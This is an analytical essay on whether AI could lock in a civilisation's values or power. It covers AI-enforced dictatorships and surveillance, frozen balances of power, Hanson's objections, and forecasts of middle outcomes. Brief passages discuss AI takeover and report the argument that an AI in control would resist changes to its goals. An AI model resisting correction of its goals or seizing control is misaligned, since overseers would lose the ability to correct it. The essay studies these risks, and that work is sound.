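Digital minds don't age, and medicine might stop humans from ageing too. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could live for ever and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators seem to lose power for reasons other than ageing, so an immortal one would still need protection from coups and invasions.

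AI could provide much of that protection. Rebellions often succeed because soldiers join them or stand aside, and loyal AI soldiers would do neither. AI could also watch everybody. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power similar to a human brain's. At that price, a full-time AI guard for each of eight billion people would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times the output of the world economy. However, the price of computing has fallen at least sixfold per decade. Even at a sixfold fall per decade, the bill would drop below $20 trillion a year after two decades, and a richer world could afford it more easily. Finnveden and colleagues expect far less surveillance to be enough, perhaps only what is needed to stop people from building dangerous weapons or escaping into space.

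Values also change because children don't fully share their parents' views. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs whose designers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator wouldn't have to spy on citizens who were designed to approve of the regime. People might also fix their own beliefs. A religious zealot, for example, could choose to become incapable of doubt. Even a democracy could lose an important source of moral progress if it designed each new generation to share its current morals.

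The remaining threats to such a regime are other countries and new inventions. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it, but a world government would have no foreign rivals. Once scientists had discovered nearly everything they could, new inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power.

### From ten years to ten million

A government could do all this in stages. MacAskill describes leaders who can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, and those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" because each period in power is long enough to arrange a longer one.

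The arithmetic is similar to that of annual risk. Suppose leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each period, and each period is twice as long as the one before. They have a 35% chance of keeping power through ten periods, which total more than 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of keeping it through 20, which total more than ten million. If the chance of losing power also halves each period, they have about an 81% chance of never losing it. The same steady fall in risk that would make a lasting muddle safe could also make a tyranny permanent.

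Finnveden and colleagues point out that a gradual start makes lock-in easier in other ways. Leaders can commit resources gradually, wait for better technology, and put off deciding what they want to make permanent. They may not even start out wanting to make anything permanent. If AI packed decades of wars and upheavals into a few years, people in power would need far more stable institutions just to live out their natural lives, and making those institutions last a thousand times longer might then take few extra resources.

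This is a serious problem for people who hope to muddle through by correcting errors as they appear. The point of no return could come before anyone has built an AI that can enforce a constitution. A critic would then see only a government with slightly too much power, a familiar problem that people have often reversed.

### A frozen balance of power

The future could also become fixed without a single ruler. Under *defence-dominance*, holding territory is much easier than taking it. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found ways round them. MacAskill argues that if defenders still had it when no new weapons were left to invent, even weak states could hold on to what they had indefinitely.

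He thinks this is most plausible in space. A few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in our galaxy and to all the other galaxies within reach. If settled star systems are easy to defend, the first division of them could last. If whoever reached a system first could keep it, the strongest party at the time would get most of them, while an auction would give most of them to the richest. Owners could still trade their systems or give them away, but the final division would depend heavily on the first.

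Two governments might also lock in the terms of their relations by treaty, with each letting the other verify that all its military and police AIs were loyal to the agreement. Both could benefit, because neither would have to keep paying for an arms race. The American and Russian governments have just let their last nuclear treaty expire, so a treaty enforced by AI would clearly appeal. But it would be as hard to correct as any other constitution enforced by AI.

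A frozen balance of power would only partly count as muddling through. Borders would be permanent because no power could conquer another, but people inside each territory could keep arguing, experimenting and changing their minds. The arrangement would also protect slow-moving owners from the fast-expanding rivals that Arnold worries about. MacAskill does not say whether it would be good overall. That probably depends on how fair the first division was and whether people could leave a territory whose ruler mistreated them.

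### Hanson's objections and the limits of distance

Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of this case in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argued that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Cities, companies and nations can outlive their members by centuries, yet their values change a great deal. Software can also last for ever, but people have to keep changing it to keep it working properly. He also argued that immortality doesn't lead to world domination, since biologists long thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely.

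These are good arguments against relying on immortality alone. *AGI and Lock-in* relies on the ability to restart an institution's founders and ask whether their successors have strayed, which no city or company has ever had. No one knows whether this would work for a million years, and Hanson's examples are a reason to doubt it. Every long-lived institution so far has drifted, including many whose founders tried hard to prevent it.

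Hanson also thinks only a very sudden takeoff by a single AI could produce a power strong enough to impose its values everywhere, and he thinks such a takeoff is unlikely. MacAskill's later essay partly answers this, because a treaty or a defence-dominant world would not need one dominant power.

Hanson's most important objection is to MacAskill's remedy, which was for humanity to reflect for a long time before making any permanent choices and to limit competition between cultures in the meantime. Hanson replies that an authority strong enough to do this could also fix its own values in place. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to make some institutions permanent to prevent a more thorough lock-in. But Hanson is right that the safeguard could cause the lock-in it is meant to prevent. This is a reason to prefer several centres of power, even though they would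 make the transition messier.

Distance sets another limit on control. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a colony on one side that asked a government on the other for instructions could wait 200,000 years for an answer. Finnveden and colleagues reply that each expedition could take its own copy of the constitution, along with a procedure for settling differences if two branches met later. That would remove the need for orders but make drift more important. If each of a billion colonies had only a one-in-a-million chance of abandoning the constitution, about a thousand would do so. Unless the loyal colonies could contain them, the galaxy would end up with a mixture of values. An institution that wanted complete control could instead stay within a few neighbouring star systems, but it would then leave the rest for somebody else.

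A locked-in civilisation might still eventually meet aliens. Hanson expects any civilisation from Earth to do so in roughly a billion years, so he says that "forever" isn't really at issue. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens could end a lock-in. But a billion years is so much longer than human history that this limit makes little practical difference to anyone deciding what to do now.

### Whether early effects wash out

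*Longtermism* is the view that improving the very long-term future is a moral priority. A common objection is that the effects of what people do today will fade, as most effects of past decisions have. Many longtermists consider human extinction an exception because its effects would obviously last, so they concentrate on preventing it.

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but eventually settles in one slot. Past upheaval is therefore weak evidence that upheaval will continue once technology has removed its causes.

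He also argues that extinction is less exceptional than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, there would be a 25% chance that our part of the universe stayed empty. Someone who thought these civilisations would be as good as ours should then value preventing extinction about 75% less than if nobody would replace us.

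AI takeover is even harder to treat as an exception. An AI that defeated humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so takeover would be bad in the long run only if that civilisation were worse than ours. Anyone who claims to know it would be worse accepts that some predictions about the quality of the distant future are possible.

This is a strong argument against making an exception only for extinction, but it doesn't fully answer the sceptics. By MacAskill's own standard, people need effects that last and whose value they can predict. He suggests that the founders of the United States may have shaped the distant future, if America builds superintelligence first and liberal ideas go into institutions that AI enforces. If so, the founders will have succeeded through a technology they never imagined. Their example is therefore better evidence that early choices can have lasting effects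 than that people can predict the value of those effects.

### What a fall of a third means

The *variance of the future's value* measures how much the possible long-run futures still differ in value. Calculating it would mean squaring the difference between each future's value and the average, weighting each result by that future's probability, and adding them up, which nobody can actually do. MacAskill's estimate that the variance will fall by about a third this century is a personal judgement that he doesn't derive from anything more basic. He attributes most of the fall to things other than extinction and AI takeover, so those two dangers account for less than a sixth of the total variance.

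On this estimate, two-thirds of the variance would remain in 2100. The standard deviation, a more familiar measure of spread, would fall by only 18%. That supports the idea of a partial muddle, in which some features of the future become permanent while most stay open.

But the estimate is an average, so it doesn't mean that muddling through has a two-thirds probability. It would be correct if some event this century had a one-in-three chance of settling everything, and nothing would be settled otherwise. It would also be correct if this century were certain to settle a third of what matters, for example by fixing the borders in space but leaving people free to decide how to live within them. Muddling through could end suddenly and completely in the first case, while in the second it would certainly continue, but over a narrower range of choices.

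The estimate also says nothing about later centuries. If each of them settled a third of whatever was still open, the process would go like this:

| Century | Share of today's variance it settles | Share still open at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 21st | 33% | 67% |
| 22nd | 22% | 44% |
| 23rd | 15% | 30% |
| 24th | 10% | 20% |
| 30th | 0.9% | 1.7% |

More than half would be settled by 2200 and nearly everything by 3000. Finnveden and colleagues argue more generally that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually. The estimate therefore makes it fairly plausible that society could muddle through for a time, but much less plausible that it could do so indefinitely.

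### The most important century, and whether to save for later

Some longtermists believe that this century is the most important ever. If the future were settled evenly over the next million years, each century would settle 0.01% of the variance, so a century that settled a third would matter over 3,000 times as much as the average one. At most two other centuries could match it, but a single later century might settle all of the remaining two-thirds. MacAskill's estimate is therefore strong support for calling this century extraordinarily important, but not for calling it the most important.

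Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century, and he names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (Karnofsky, 2021), he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* has since added much of the missing detail on what is feasible, but less on what is likely.

The estimate also affects whether donors who want to improve the long-run future should spend now or invest for later. Suppose a donor's influence is proportional to their share of the world's wealth. A fund that earns 5% a year while the world economy grows by 3% will multiply its share by about 6.8 in a century. If a third of the variance has gone by then, only two-thirds as much is left to influence, so the invested money would have about 4.6 times as much influence as money spent today.

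Saving is therefore the better choice in this example unless there is less than a 22% chance that the fund survives with its purpose intact and outsiders still have influence. An annual risk of about 1.5% would bring the chance that low. Saving would also stop being the better choice if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year and the fund still earned 5%, because the fund's share would shrink by more than 99%.

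A fund that owned AI companies might keep up, and it would be very valuable just before an auction of star systems, but it might be nearly useless afterwards. So the case for saving depends less on how much will still be undecided in 2100 than on whether money will still buy influence over it. The case for acting now is also weaker if nobody can steer this century's important events.

### Forecasts of a middle outcome

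Several surveys have asked people directly about outcomes between triumph and disaster. In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, researchers assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and gave probabilities for the long-run effect on humanity. There were 2,704 answers:

| Long-run effect | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% |
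| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Disastrous, with extinction as the example | 5% | 9% |

On average, researchers gave the three middle categories a combined 68%. But "neutral" describes how good the outcome is, not whether it is settled. A permanent world government that did as much good as harm would be neutral but decisive. A muddle could be very good or very bad for the people living through it and still leave the long-run future open. Some researchers may also have chosen "neutral" because they expected large benefits and harms to cancel out. The survey is evidence that most AI researchers don't expect an extreme result, but we can learn very little from it about how many expect a muddle.

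Another set of forecasts comes closer to the question. In 2023 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, divided the possibilities partly by whether civilisation would recognisably continue. They gave no probabilities, but the forecasting site Metaculus has collected some in Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). These were the figures from 230 forecasters in July 2025:

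| World | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | AI turns out to be much less important than people expected | 11.8% |
| Futurama | Civilisation recognisably continues, and AI mostly improves life | 27.1% |
| AI-Dystopia | Civilisation recognisably continues, and AI mostly makes life worse | 24.7% |
| Singularia | AI replaces civilisation as we know it with something wonderful | 20% |
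| Paperclipalypse | AI destroys civilisation | 16.5% |

The Futurama and AI-Dystopia worlds had a combined probability of about 52%. By October 2025, the figure on Metaculus was 56%. These two worlds are the closest to muddling through, but either could include a lock-in. For example, a dictatorship that used AI to entrench itself would easily fit into AI-Dystopia.

The question also closes at the start of 2050. If humanity muddled through until then and met catastrophe the next year, a prediction of Futurama would still be scored as correct. Aaronson and Barak say that humanity could move from one world to another. Forecasters also have little reason to predict Paperclipalypse, because no one would be alive to award them points if they were right.

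*The Economics of p(doom)* (2026) explains why a middle outcome might not last. Growiec and Prettner ask whether transformative AI will arrive, whether it will take over the most important decisions, whether its goals will be good for humans, and whether it will correct those goals if they are mistaken. If yes and no are equally likely for each question, there is a 50% chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive and a 25% chance that it arrives but humans stay in charge. The remaining 25% splits into a 19% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of lasting abundance.

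These numbers are only an illustration, but Growiec and Prettner doubt that humans could stay in charge for long, partly because of the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They also expect an AI in control to resist any change to its goals, so its values would become permanent even if nobody wrote a constitution. The argument about competition is persuasive where nobody enforces limits, but weaker if governments can agree to keep certain decisions in human hands, as they have kept some profitable but dangerous technologies under control.

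Foreign policy specialists are not confident that governments will manage this. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported that the experts disagreed about almost everything but agreed that governments were failing to keep pace. They also thought AI companies were already gaining power relative to the public sector.

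Most of these forecasts also predate the progress of 2026, which surprised almost every group whose predictions Todd scored in October. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things the leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

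The largest error was in mathematics. In the latest round of AI Impacts' survey, over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years early. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

This makes AI-Fizzle look much less likely than it did in 2025. If forecasters dropped it and kept the other four worlds in the same proportions, Futurama and AI-Dystopia would together rise to about 59%. But faster progress is also a reason to shift some of that probability to the two worlds in which civilisation doesn't recognisably continue, so those two middle worlds might not gain at all.

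Todd's results are weaker evidence about whether the outcome will be good or bad. Forecasters were mostly wrong about what AI would be able to do, but largely right that it would not yet have much effect on economic output or employment. Their record is therefore better on how quickly society changes than on how quickly AI improves.
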